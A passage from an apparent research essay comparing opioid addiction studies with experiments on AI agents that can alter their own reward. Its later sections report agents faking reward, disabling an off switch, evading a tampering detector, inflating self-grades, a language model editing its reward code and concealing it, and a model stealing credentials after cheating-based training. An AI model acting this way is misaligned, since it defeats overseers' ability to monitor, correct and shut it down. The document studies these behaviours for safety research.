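Researchers estimate k by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. In *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine*, Nkrumah, Wetzel and colleagues (2026) used 27 such choices with imaginary money. In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999) gave 56 heroin users and 60 people of similar age a one-in-six chance of receiving a reward they had chosen. The heroin users' discount rates were on average twice as high. For example, suppose k is 0.08 per day for a heroin user and 0.04 for someone who doesn't use drugs. Then €100 received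 later would be worth the following to each of them today.

| Delay | Heroin user (k = 0.08) | Non-user (k = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | €64 | €78 |
| 30 days | €29 | €45 |
| 180 days | €6 | €12 |

Suppose a person can earn €35 today from casual work, or spend the day on training that brings in €100 a month later. Someone with the lower discount rate values that €100 at €45 today, so they take the training. Someone with the higher rate takes the casual work, which brings in €35 more today but €65 less in total. For the same reason, they would refuse to put €35 aside for a month even if it grew to €100. Steep discounting can therefore strengthen the drive for income now and weaken the motive to save. Δ would be negative in a study that measured savings, but might be positive in one that measured the urgency of getting cash.

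Unlike discounting with a constant factor γ, hyperbolic discounting also makes people change their minds. Offered €50 now or €100 in 30 days, a person with k = 0.08 takes the €50. A year in advance, the same person prefers to wait the extra 30 days for €100, because the extra delay hardly matters when both sums are so far off. They may sincerely plan to save and then spend the money when it arrives.

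Most other studies also find that opioid users discount more steeply. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* reports a pooled difference of 0.76 standard deviations for opioid users and 0.87 for stimulant users. But *Decomposing decision mechanisms in female substance use disorder*, from 2025, found no statistically significant difference in how women with and without addictions discounted gains.

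These comparisons don't show that addiction caused the difference. Becker and Murphy's theory predicts that impatient people are more likely to become addicted, so a high k may come before the drug use. Giordano, Bickel and Loewenstein (2002), in *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin*, avoided this problem by testing the same 13 people with and without a recent dose. When mildly deprived, they discounted both heroin and money more steeply. A captured reward system may make money most urgent when the reward is missing, even if the person is fairly patient at other times.

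An agent that discounts the future steeply also has less reason to build up defences or reserves, even if it will go to great lengths to get its next dose. The same effect appeared in the earlier calculation about guarding a reward signal.

### Wanting without liking

The demand curve and Becker and Murphy's model both assume that an agent's pursuit of a reward indicates how much it values the reward. In 1993, the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that this assumption fails in addiction. Their theory, incentive sensitisation, is that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system overreact to drugs and to anything associated with them, such as a pipe or a street corner. The person then wants the drug more and more without enjoying it more, and may still want it after deciding to stop.

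Experiments on taste support the distinction. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, so researchers can judge their pleasure separately from their appetite. Berridge and Valenstein found in 1991 that electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus could make rats eat more without making them show more signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine stop seeking food but still respond normally to the taste of sugar.

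If wanting can grow without any increase in enjoyment, an agent's demand may keep rising even after it has enough resources for full enjoyment. The tampered robot is different because its reward is already at its maximum, so it can use more resources only to protect that reward. Growth in wanting is also closer to a corrupted objective than Becker and Murphy's account is, because repeated use changes what drives the person's behaviour as well as the circumstances they act in.

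But becoming more sensitive to a drug doesn't guarantee that an animal will choose it over other rewards. In Lenoir and colleagues' experiment, cocaine made rats run around their cages more and more with repeated injections, a standard sign of sensitisation. The response peaked by the fifth day and stayed high, yet the rats kept choosing sweet water over cocaine.

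## Do addicted people seek more money, and does supplying the drug change that?

Heroin users in Baltimore committed crimes on about four times as many days a year when they were addicted as when they were not, and most of these crimes could bring in money or drugs. In Harlem, the heaviest users had the highest incomes but spent nearly all the extra money on drugs. Users tend to seek less illegal income when a clinic supplies an opioid, which suggests that much of the extra demand for money comes from the price of the drug. The evidence that addiction lowers savings is weaker, because most of the people studied were poor and saved little anyway.

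### The same men on and off heroin

Ball, Shaffer and Nurco (1983), in *The Day-to-Day Criminality of Heroin Addicts in Baltimore*, studied 354 men sampled at random, within groups based on race and year, from the opiate users whom the city's police had arrested or identified between 1952 and 1976. In interviews of about three hours, each man described every period when he was addicted and every period when he was off opiates, excluding time in prison. The researchers counted crime-days, meaning days on which a man committed at least one crime other than using or possessing drugs.

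The men committed crimes on an average of 255 days a year while addicted and 65 while off opiates. The table shows the share of days on which they committed each type of crime during their first period of addiction and their first period off opiates. The shares add up to more than the total because a man could commit several types of crime on one day.

| Type of crime | First addicted period | First period off opiates |
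|---|---|---|
| Theft | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| Drug dealing | 23.1% | 6.3% |
| Confidence tricks and forgery | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Violence | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Other, such as illegal gambling or handling stolen goods | 27.6% | 8.2% |
| Any crime | 69.8% | 22.4% |

This design nearly compares an agent with its own intact self. Addicted and drug-free periods alternated through the men's lives, so ageing alone can't explain the difference. But 35 of the men never had a period off opiates, and the others weren't assigned to their drug-free periods at random. A man who found a steady job or a partner might have given up both heroin and theft as a result. The figures also rely on the men's memories. An earlier check against official records found no sign that they hid or exaggerated their crimes, though they often misdated arrests and convictions by a year.

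In *Trends in the Commission of Crime Among Narcotic Addicts Over Successive Periods*, Nurco, Shaffer and colleagues (1983) followed individual men from one period to the next. The 153 men with at least four addicted periods averaged 234, 259, 280 and 255 crime-days a year in the first four. Their drug dealing rose from 73 days a year to 126 in the third period, then fell to 106 in the fourth, while theft showed no clear trend. Their search for income therefore didn't keep escalating, unlike cocaine intake in Lenoir and colleagues' rats. Individual men varied widely, from those who committed little crime to those who committed hundreds of offences.

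Crime-days don't measure total income. A man who stops stealing may take a job that pays more, and so still seek as much money as before. To find out whether addicted people bring in more money overall, we need records of their income from all sources.

### Where the money went

For *The Economic Behavior of Street Opiate Users*, Johnson, Goldstein and colleagues (1983) collected such accounts from 201 people in East and Central Harlem in the early 1980s. Former heroin users recruited the participants on the street, and researchers interviewed the participants repeatedly about the previous day or week. The interviews covered at least 33 days per person, and the researchers scaled the results up to a year. Irregular users took heroin on no more than two days a week, regular users on three to five, and daily users on six or seven.

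| Average cash per year | Irregular users | Regular users | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from crime | $4,404 | $7,010 | $11,252 |
| Other income | $4,551 | $4,556 | $4,209 |
| Total income | $8,955 | $11,566 | $15,461 |
| Spending on drugs | $3,699 | $6,019 | $9,990 |
| Spending on food | $1,099 | $1,038 | $1,183 |
| "Savings" | $872 | $548 | $327 |

Daily users brought in $6,506 more than irregular users and spent $6,291 more on drugs. They earned more from theft and similar crimes because they committed them on more days, though each crime brought in no more money than it did for the other groups. Their income from other sources was about the same, so they weren't simply replacing wages with stolen money.

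The savings in the table were mostly sums of less than $10 left over at the end of the day, and they were usually gone early the next morning. Almost nobody had a bank account. Daily users saved about 2 percent of their income and irregular users about 10 percent, but the difference in the amounts saved was not statistically significant.

The users also acquired more than their cash spending shows. Daily users consumed more than $17,000 worth of drugs a year but bought only about $10,000 worth with cash. They got much of the rest by working for dealers, such as by bringing them customers, or by sharing other people's drugs. They also cut their other expenses by staying with relatives or sleeping in abandoned buildings. Walters, in *"Taking Care of Business" Updated*, similarly found that committed daily users spent most of their time obtaining money and the connections they needed. A study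 that counted only money would miss the work users did for drugs and the effort they put into finding dealers.

The Harlem figures compare different people, so higher income could be a cause of daily heroin use rather than a result of it. Someone who is good at stealing, for example, can afford to use heroin every day. The Baltimore study is better evidence that addiction makes people seek more income, though the Harlem study is more informative about what happens to that income.

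### When heroin becomes more expensive

If users seek money to pay for heroin, a rise in its price should increase crime. Silverman and Spruill (1977), in *Urban Crime and the Price of Heroin*, compared monthly heroin prices in Detroit with crimes reported to police. They estimated that a 50 percent increase in price would cut heroin use by 13 percent and raise property crime by 14 percent, with the largest effects on burglary and robbery in poor, non-white neighbourhoods.

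These estimates imply that spending on heroin would rise by about 30 percent, because users would buy 0.87 times as much at 1.5 times the price. Illegal income might have to rise even more. Suppose a user spends $100 a week on heroin, half from wages and half from theft. After the price rise, the user spends about $130. If wages still cover only $50 of that, theft has to cover the other $80, about 60 percent more than before, even though the user is buying less heroin.

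A later study, *More drugs, less crime* (Wendel, Curtis and colleagues, 2012), reports that the price of heroin in New York fell from $3,000–3,600 per pure gram in the early 1980s to $1,800–2,100 in 2000. The study tested whether one year's drug prices helped predict the next year's crime between 1985 and 2007. The prices of heroin, powder cocaine and crack all helped predict larceny (theft without force or breaking in), but larceny didn't help predict any of the prices.

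That order of events fits the idea that people steal to buy drugs, but something else could have affected both prices and crime. The price of heroin also helped predict assaults, which seldom raise money. Fights over the drug trade or some wider change in the city might explain this, and 23 years of data are too few to easily separate these possibilities. The Detroit and New York results concern whole cities, so neither shows whether drug users committed the extra crimes.

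### When a clinic supplies the drug

A clinic that provides heroin, or a substitute such as methadone, lets users get the drug for little more than the time it takes to attend. This is a human version of Mallen's proposal to satisfy an AI's easily met wants. If users seek money mainly to pay for the drug, supplying it should reduce their illegal income even while they remain dependent on an opioid.

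The cleanest comparison is between people who receive a substitute drug and people waiting for one. *Interim opioid agonist treatment for opioid addiction*, a systematic review, covers programmes that give people medication until a full treatment place becomes available. In one trial, people on interim treatment got less money from illegal sources and spent fewer days on illegal activities than people on a waiting list, after both 4 and 10 months. Another trial found no significant difference on most measures of arrests and severe crimes. But arrests are a poor measure of income-seeking, since Ball and colleagues had earlier found that fewer than 1 percent of crimes in their Baltimore sample led to an arrest.

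Trials of prescribed heroin usually compare it with methadone, which is also an opioid. If both groups commit less crime, the difference between them will be smaller than the effect of supplying an opioid. A review quoted in Drug War Facts' *Heroin-Assisted Treatment* counted six randomised trials with more than 1,500 patients, in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Germany, Canada and England. Most patients had used heroin for a long time and had not done well on standard treatment.

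Both groups did commit less crime, according to *Exploring why patients in heroin-assisted treatment are getting incarcerated*, and in some of the trials the fall was significantly larger with heroin. The trials differed in their design:

- **The Netherlands.** *Medical prescription of heroin to treatment resistant heroin addicts* (2003) reports two trials with 549 participants in six cities. For 12 months, one group could have up to 1,000 milligrams of heroin a day as well as methadone, while the other received only methadone.
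- **Germany.** The trial took place in seven cities and included 1,032 patients, who received either heroin or methadone along with psychological and social support. After 12 months, 67 percent of the heroin group were still in treatment, according to *Substitution treatment for opioid addicts in Germany*.
- **England.** The trial ran for six months at three sites. *'This is hardcore'*, a later study of a heroin clinic in Middlesbrough, describes large falls in street heroin use and better retention than with standard treatment.
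- **Canada.** The trial's cost study found results consistent with the Dutch ones despite the differences in design, as quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Effectiveness of Heroin-Assisted Treatment Compared With Methadone Maintenance*.

The Dutch researchers judged success by a combination of physical health, mental health and social functioning. Among people who inhaled heroin, 50 percent of those given the drug improved enough to count as a success, compared with 27 percent of those given methadone alone. Among people who injected, the figures were 56 and 31 percent. These results support supplying the drug as a treatment, but we can't tell from a combined score how much less money the patients sought.

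The patients' progress depended on continued supply. *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy* recounts that when the trial ended and the clinics stopped providing heroin, 94 of the 115 patients who had responded to it got worse quickly. A letter to the British Medical Journal, *Prescription of heroin to treatment resistant heroin addicts* (2004), pointed out that these patients knew they would have a fair chance of getting heroin again if they deteriorated. Some of the decline may have been a response to that incentive. Still, a year of easy supply hadn't removed the patients' desire for heroin, and they had reason to do what they could to get the supply back.

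People may also replace illegal income with wages. *Evaluation of a community-based integrated heroin addiction treatment model in Chinese patients* followed 210 patients for two years. The share committing crimes fell from 32.4 to 1.6 percent, and the share with jobs rose from 24.3 to 50.8 percent. In *Impact of One-Year Methadone Maintenance Treatment in Heroin Users in Jiangsu Province*, theft, robbery and prostitution to pay for drugs all declined after a year on methadone. Neither study had a control group, and people often enter treatment when their lives are at their worst, so some would probably have improved without treatment.

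Patients who commit less crime may still seek as much money, because some of them find work. A patient who gives up $100 of theft and takes a job that pays $100 seeks the same amount as before but does less harm. *New Approaches in Drug Dependence*, a review, reports that employment rose from 4.4 to 10.6 percent in the German research on prescribed heroin. Most patients still had no job, so for them the fall in crime may mean that they put less effort into getting money.

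### Drugs that change what people want

Heroin users have to pay for heroin, so it is hard to tell whether the drug has changed how much they want other things. Treatment for Parkinson's disease offers a different kind of evidence. Patients often take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine, to help them move. Doctors prescribe these drugs, so patients don't have to steal to get them, but some still develop strong urges they can't control.

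Weintraub and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, studied 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. Among patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1 percent had at least one impulse control disorder, compared with 6.9 percent of other patients. In the whole group, 5.7 percent bought things compulsively, 5.0 percent had a gambling problem, 4.3 percent had binge-eating disorder and 3.5 percent had compulsive sexual behaviour.

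Most patients on the drugs had none of these problems. The comparison was between different patients at one point in time, so those on agonists may have differed from the others in age or other ways that affect the risk. But doctors often find that the urges fade when a patient reduces or stops the drug, which suggests that the drug is at least partly responsible.

These patients did not develop a general desire for resources. Compulsive shoppers need money but soon spend it, and gamblers try to win money but on average lose it. Binge eating and compulsive sex needn't involve much money. For the shoppers and gamblers, Δ is probably positive for the urgency of getting cash and negative for savings. Altering a reward system can reduce a person's wealth even when the drug that alters it is cheap and legal.

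### How much addiction itself explains

People who become addicted may already differ from those who don't. *Criminal charges prior to and after initiation of office-based buprenorphine treatment* examined the records of 252 patients prescribed buprenorphine, another heroin substitute. Within two years of starting treatment, 38 percent faced criminal charges. All of those charged had also faced charges before treatment, as had 68 percent of the other patients. Some of the crime in studies of addicts may therefore reflect habits that a drug supply doesn't change. The Baltimore study largely avoids this problem because it compares each man with himself at different times. But the police had already identified all the men as drug users, so they may not represent people who used heroin without attracting attention.

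Illegality probably matters a great deal, because it makes the drug expensive and its supply unreliable. *Social Behavior Public Policy and Nonharmful Drug Use* describes O'Donnell's 1969 study of all the narcotic addicts who could be found in Kentucky. More than 90% of the men who got their drugs legally were working effectively in established occupations, and their work typically improved after they secured a stable source. Doctors may have been more willing to supply men who already had jobs, but the improvement over time makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

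Addiction can also damage a person's ability to earn. Someone who spends the morning in withdrawal may want more money than before but get less. If so, studies of income understate how much more the person wants. This damage varies between people. The surgeon William Halsted was so productive at Johns Hopkins that his colleague William Osler believed he had given up morphine, according to an account in the online Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. Osler later found that he was still taking it.

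Poverty makes the evidence on savings hard to interpret. The Harlem users' income from sources other than crime averaged about $4,400 a year, slightly below the federal poverty line for a single person. People that poor seldom save much whether or not they use drugs. The users also had few safe places to keep money, and the people around them were often looking for money.

The hypothesis that capture raises income-seeking but lowers accumulation therefore has uneven support. The claim about income-seeking fits the evidence where each dose is expensive. In Baltimore, men committed more crime when they were addicted, and people on interim treatment got less money from illegal sources than those on a waiting list. The claim fits poorly where the supply is cheap and secure, as it was for the working men in Kentucky. The claim about accumulation fits the Harlem accounts and the spending of some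 Parkinson's patients, but neither study measured the same person's savings before and after capture. Steep discounting of later rewards would also lower savings, and it may come before the addiction.

### How people differ from artificial agents

An addicted person still wants other things. Daily users in Harlem spent slightly more on food than irregular users did, and gave their families about $730 a year. A drug adds a strong new want to the existing ones, whereas tampering can replace an AI system's whole objective. Hunger and rent give an addicted person more reasons to get money, while affection or guilt may stop them from stealing it. A fully corrupted AI could lack both kinds of motive, so we can't infer from an addict's total demand for resources whether the AI's would be higher or lower.

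People also have limited energy and time. The men in Baltimore committed crimes on an average of 255 days a year, and daily users in Harlem raised their income by working on more days, but neither group could exceed 365 days a year. An AI system could work without sleep, run many copies of itself or improve its methods, so an equal increase in wanting might lead it to acquire far more than a person would.

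The body also limits demand. However cheap heroin is, a person can take only so much in a day, and the Dutch trial's maximum dose was one gram. An AI system with no cap on its reward has no such limit. If its reward is capped, it may need less than an addict does, because a signal fixed at the maximum doesn't wear off after a few hours as a dose of heroin does.

Finally, heroin impairs the person who takes it, and withdrawal makes the next dose seem more urgent than anything later. Tampering with an AI system's reward doesn't necessarily affect its ability to plan. A patient system that expected its owners to restore the original reward would have good reason to build reserves and defences, which hardly any of the Harlem users did. The low savings of addicted people are therefore a poor guide to how much such a system would accumulate.

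## What do agents do in experiments when they can alter their reward?

Researchers have given several artificial agents the chance to alter their own reward, so we can observe what they do instead of inferring it from addicted people. Most agents that altered their reward neglected their task. Some stayed in one place, some kept moving almost at random, and some still did the task. A few hid what they had done. No researchers reported an agent gathering extra resources to protect the change, but most of the experiments offered nothing to gather and included nobody who might undo it. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that tampering can reduce work on the original task, but little evidence about whether agents would seek resources to protect the change.

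### A bucket, a flask and an off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small tests in which an agent moves around a grid for up to 100 steps. The agent sees its reward but not a second score, which measures what the researchers want.

In one test, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes by walking over them. At each step, each tomato has a 3 percent chance of drying out, and the agent earns a point for every tomato that looks watered. If the agent steps onto a square with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered.

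The researchers trained two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering, so they earned a high reward and a low hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, estimate the highest possible reward at about 55 and the highest hidden score at about 15. An agent gets the most reward by staying under the bucket until the episode ends. Nothing else in the grid would increase its reward, and nobody can take the bucket away.

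A second test lets the agent damage its own settings. Gold is worth 50 points and ends the episode, the agent loses 1 point per step, and a flask of whisky on the way is worth 5. An agent that drinks the whisky then moves at random nine times out of ten. Drinking raises the agent's score only if it delays the gold by fewer than about five steps, which is unlikely. Rainbow drank anyway, because its usual learning rule values each move as if the agent will make the best moves afterwards. Rainbow avoided the flask when it used Sarsa, a rule that learns from the moves the agent actually makes. The drunk agent's goal is still the gold, so if it collects less, that is because its abilities are weaker, not because its objective is corrupted.

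In a third grid from the same set of tests, the agent's path crosses a square that stops it half the time, and a button off the path disables this off switch. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow didn't. Nobody had tampered with A2C's reward, so this is a baseline for how an ordinary agent may protect its continued operation. Leike and colleagues didn't put the bucket and the off switch in the same grid, so they didn't test whether an agent with a faked reward presses the button more often.

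Çağatan and Zhao gave text versions of these grids to four language models, with episodes of up to 50 steps. The table shows their average scores on the tomato test.

| Model | Reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The gaps suggest that the first three models used the bucket, but we can't tell from average scores whether they stayed under it or moved in and out. The prompts didn't mention any goal or reward, so a model could also have stepped there by accident. On the off-switch test, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an item to collect, which made it look willing to be stopped. All four models came close to the maximum score on the whisky test.

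### Standing on the wrong tile

Most of these episodes end quickly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) instead runs agents for a million steps in a grid of 25 squares that never resets. Goal tiles give a reward of 0.9 per step and empty tiles give 0.1. One corrupt tile appears to give 1, but its true reward is 0. The agent finds this tile, where its sensor is already wrong, rather than breaking the sensor itself.

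The researchers compared three kinds of agent. Q-learning nearly always takes the action that has looked best so far. Softmax favours such actions but tries others more often. A quantilising agent explores the grid, picks a random tile from those that appear to give more reward than a set threshold, and stays there. The table gives average rewards per step over 100 runs, with the quantilising agent's threshold at 0.2.

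| Agent | Goal tiles | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 1 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Quantilising | 1 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Q-learning | 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 4 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising | 4 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, where the observed reward was only 0.1 per step higher than on a goal tile. The quantilising agent did better because it didn't always choose the tile with the highest observed reward. If it picks evenly among four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, its true reward should average 4/5 × 0.9 = 0.72, close to the measured 0.74.

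The Q-learning agent ends up standing still, but an agent with a perfect sensor would also have walked to the best tile and stayed there. This grid therefore can't show whether corruption makes an agent less active.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software package for general learning agents, includes a demonstration in which an agent can visit a special tile once to replace all its later rewards with the largest whole number the program can safely represent, about 10¹⁶. The agent doesn't have to stay on the tile, and every later action yields the same reward, so it has no reward-based reason to prefer resting to roaming. The designers would have to add something that could restore the old reward to test whether such an agent would defend itself.

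### Rewards that an agent can pick up and carry

In *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an agent acts in three-dimensional rooms where the distance between two blocks represents its reward. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the reward briefly, and moving the other corrupts it for the rest of the episode.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents in one of these worlds. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reward the agent read ever differed from the correct reward by more than 10 points.

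| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, with its reward in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of each action | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |

The first two rows compare an agent that can tamper with one that can't. Both used the same learning program in the same rooms, but the one that could tamper trained for three times as long. It went straight to the blocks, carried them to new positions and ignored the apples. The 6 percent in the first row shows that an agent with nothing to gain from the blocks still disturbed them sometimes, so counting every disturbance as deliberate would overstate how much agents tamper.

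The approval agent, by contrast, received a rating for each action and considered only that immediate rating when choosing. It gathered apples until it came close to a block, threw the block to raise its rating, then went back to the apples. This fits the theory that a short-sighted agent takes a chance to tamper but doesn't look for one. In the last row, the agent received ratings for a second, randomly chosen action that it hadn't necessarily taken. Tampering then raised the ratings of all actions equally, so training didn't favour tampering.

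The tampering detector subtracted points for suspected tampering and ended the episode when it calculated that tampering was more likely than not. It caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent that had trained without it. But an agent that trained with the detector eventually learned to move between the two blocks, shifting each a little at a time. This agent tampered without being stopped in 46 percent of episodes.

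This is the closest result in REALab to an agent protecting a tampered reward. The agent needed a new technique, but no extra equipment or territory. It didn't need to foresee interference, because training penalised the clumsier methods until the agent found one that worked. We can't tell from this whether an agent would prepare for a threat it had never encountered.

### Agents that could satisfy their own needs

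A reward can also wear off, as a dose of heroin does. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents three artificial needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open something. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows at every step. The agent's total discomfort is the sum of the squares of the needs,

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

and it earns reward whenever D falls. Over an episode, these rewards add up to D at the start minus D at the end. Since D starts at 0.75 and can't go below zero, no agent can earn more than 0.75 from relief, however often it satisfies itself.

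The main task was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. An agent that finished in 17 steps would earn about 0.98 for the task, more than the total reward available for relieving its needs. Metoyer then let some agents use an action that set all three needs to zero without a penalty.

Only 2 of 80 training runs with a working reset action solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 where the same action did nothing. In a second task, none of the 20 runs with a working reset succeeded, while all 20 of the others did. The agents kept moving after a reset. Their episodes lasted 607 to 635 steps on average, and their choices were almost as varied as random ones. They kept D very low, at about 0.02 to 0.04 on average. They used the reset on 6 to 10 percent of steps when the needs grew slowly and 19 to 27 percent when they grew quickly, whereas a random agent would use it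 on 14 percent.

Metoyer calculated that these agents could have earned at least 1.46 in every layout tested by resetting once or twice and also completing the task, but they earned about 0.7. Their inactivity on the task was therefore a failure to learn, and it is weak evidence of how an agent that had mastered the same reward would behave.

Part of the reason may be that the needs normally guide learning. Picking up the key and opening the door bring relief, but hardly any if the agent has just reset its needs. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no artificial needs solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that could reset their needs solved it in only 1 of 20 under one setting of those needs.

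Charging for each reset restored the task. The table shows the results for that setting.

| Cost per reset | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.1, agents in 7 of the 20 runs still used the reset at least once per episode, and all of them completed the task. An agent can therefore both tamper with its reward and do its task, as it does in the plan that earns the most reward.

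Nobody could remove the reset action, so the agents had nothing to protect. The key was the only useful object. Agents with the free reset picked it up in 73 to 92 percent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent. They were wandering almost at random, so a researcher who counted only key pickups might have wrongly concluded that they were seeking keys.

The collapse doesn't depend on these particular needs. In the follow-up *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a computer search chose the extra reward. Agents solved the task in all 20 runs without a reset action, but in 4 of 20 with one. Agents that had the reset used it on about 8 percent of steps late in training, again less often than a random agent would.

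### Language models that grade themselves

A language model can tamper with its reward simply by writing a higher number if its grade of its own work sets that reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise news articles, judge whether film reviews were positive and do simple arithmetic. Each model trained for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the first, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward.

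Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy. When grades set the reward, inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. When grades had no effect, it was still about 0.55 for summaries but zero or slightly negative for the other two tasks. More than half of the inflation for summaries was therefore overconfidence that the model showed anyway, though without the second condition all of it would have been attributed to tampering.

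Llama mostly abandoned the task of writing summaries. Its reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed low, at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. Mistral, by contrast, kept getting about 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Grades can't exceed 1, so its inflation on that task was at most about 0.25.

Mistral's reward no longer depended on its answers, so the reward gave it no incentive to keep doing sums. It may have kept the skill because nothing in training discouraged it. Neither model could acquire anything or prevent the researchers from taking over the grading, so the experiment did not test the demand for protection. But the comparison isolates the effect of control over reward, because the second and third conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade counted.

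### A model that edited its reward and hid it

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a language model that could edit the code that set its reward. The researchers first trained it on tasks that rewarded milder cheating. It learned to echo users' political views, then to alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, they gave it access to a copy of its own training code, which they had never trained it to change.

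The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent. Turner's figure of 8 in 33,000 seems to refer to the same experiment. In seven of the 45 trials, the model also changed a file to hide what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to alter its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

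Those seven cases are direct evidence of a language model protecting a change to its reward, but they don't necessarily show that the model expected to lose the reward later. Its training had already taught it to cover up unfinished work, and it may have just kept doing so. Comparing it with the helpful model can't test this explanation, because the helpful model never had any tampering to hide. A better comparison would be a model that was also trained to cover up unfinished work but whose reward the researchers had left intact.

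The setting also made tampering easier. Anthropic told the model that it was in training and gave it a private space to plan. Further training to be harmless did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training the model to stop flattering users reduced the rate a lot, but not to zero. The counts include only the edit and the cover-up, so they don't show whether the model would have kept working under its new reward or looked for computing power to keep that reward.

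### What a decisive experiment would record

Studies of self-preservation have a similar gap. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two of them and finds weak evidence that language models try to preserve themselves. Both studies confronted models with an immediate threat, and neither tested whether a model would acquire resources or act far in advance to prevent a threat.

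A decisive experiment would start with many copies of one trained agent in a world that keeps running. The warehouse would work if it had spare batteries to collect, doors to lock and a technician who sometimes repairs faulty robots. The researchers would choose half the copies at random and set their reward to its maximum. The other half would keep the original reward as the control.

Choosing the copies at random matters because agents that tamper on their own may already differ from those that don't. Waiting for 100 cases of tampering would also take about 73,000 trials at the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

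The researchers would record each robot's income, its holdings and its protective actions, such as hiding backups or blocking the technician, before and after the change. Suppose the tampered robots' average stock of batteries falls from 4 to 1, while the intact robots' stock rises from 4 to 5. The effect of tampering on holdings is then

(1 − 4) − (5 − 4) = −4.

If protective actions rise from 0 to 6 a day among the tampered robots and from 0 to 1 among the intact ones, the effect on protection is +5 actions a day. A single score for resource-seeking would hide that the two effects went in opposite directions.

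Half the robots in each group should face a real chance of repair, and the other half should have good evidence that nobody will interfere. If tampered robots build defences only when they expect repair, that supports the argument that they guard their reward. If they build none in either case, they may be inert, or they may not understand the threat. A separate test of planning and navigation would show whether the change had damaged the robots' abilities, which would help distinguish these explanations.

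The researchers should also test some copies with learning switched off, because further training can by itself favour behaviour that keeps a robot running. Other copies should be able to tamper with their reward themselves. The researchers should start recording these copies before they discover this ability, since an agent that plans to take over its reward may gather resources in advance.

The same design would work for language models that run a computer system. Researchers could count the access and computing power each model takes beyond what its job requires, as the SysAdmin test does, and check for hidden copies and altered logs. They would need a record that the model can't edit, because a model that hides its tampering might also hide what it takes.

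## Do models trained on faulty rewards reach for more resources?

Some models trained on faulty rewards seek extra access when it would raise their score. In one experiment, a language model trained on tasks it could pass by cheating later stole credentials and attacked simulated computer systems to raise its score. It had launched no such attacks before that training. Its developers found no sign that it tried to protect itself, and it behaved well when no score was at stake. Most other studies of corrupted training record hostile statements, deception or sabotage, and don't test whether a model takes money, computing power or access. Their results conflict: some models that learn to cheat become broadly hostile, while others only cheat more.

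### Insecure code and talk of ruling people

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on example answers so that it gives similar ones. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were hostile or harmful, and some said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, which means that training on a narrow fault leads to broad bad behaviour.

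In two further controls, models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the broad change, which appeared when the examples showed an assistant harming a user who trusted it.

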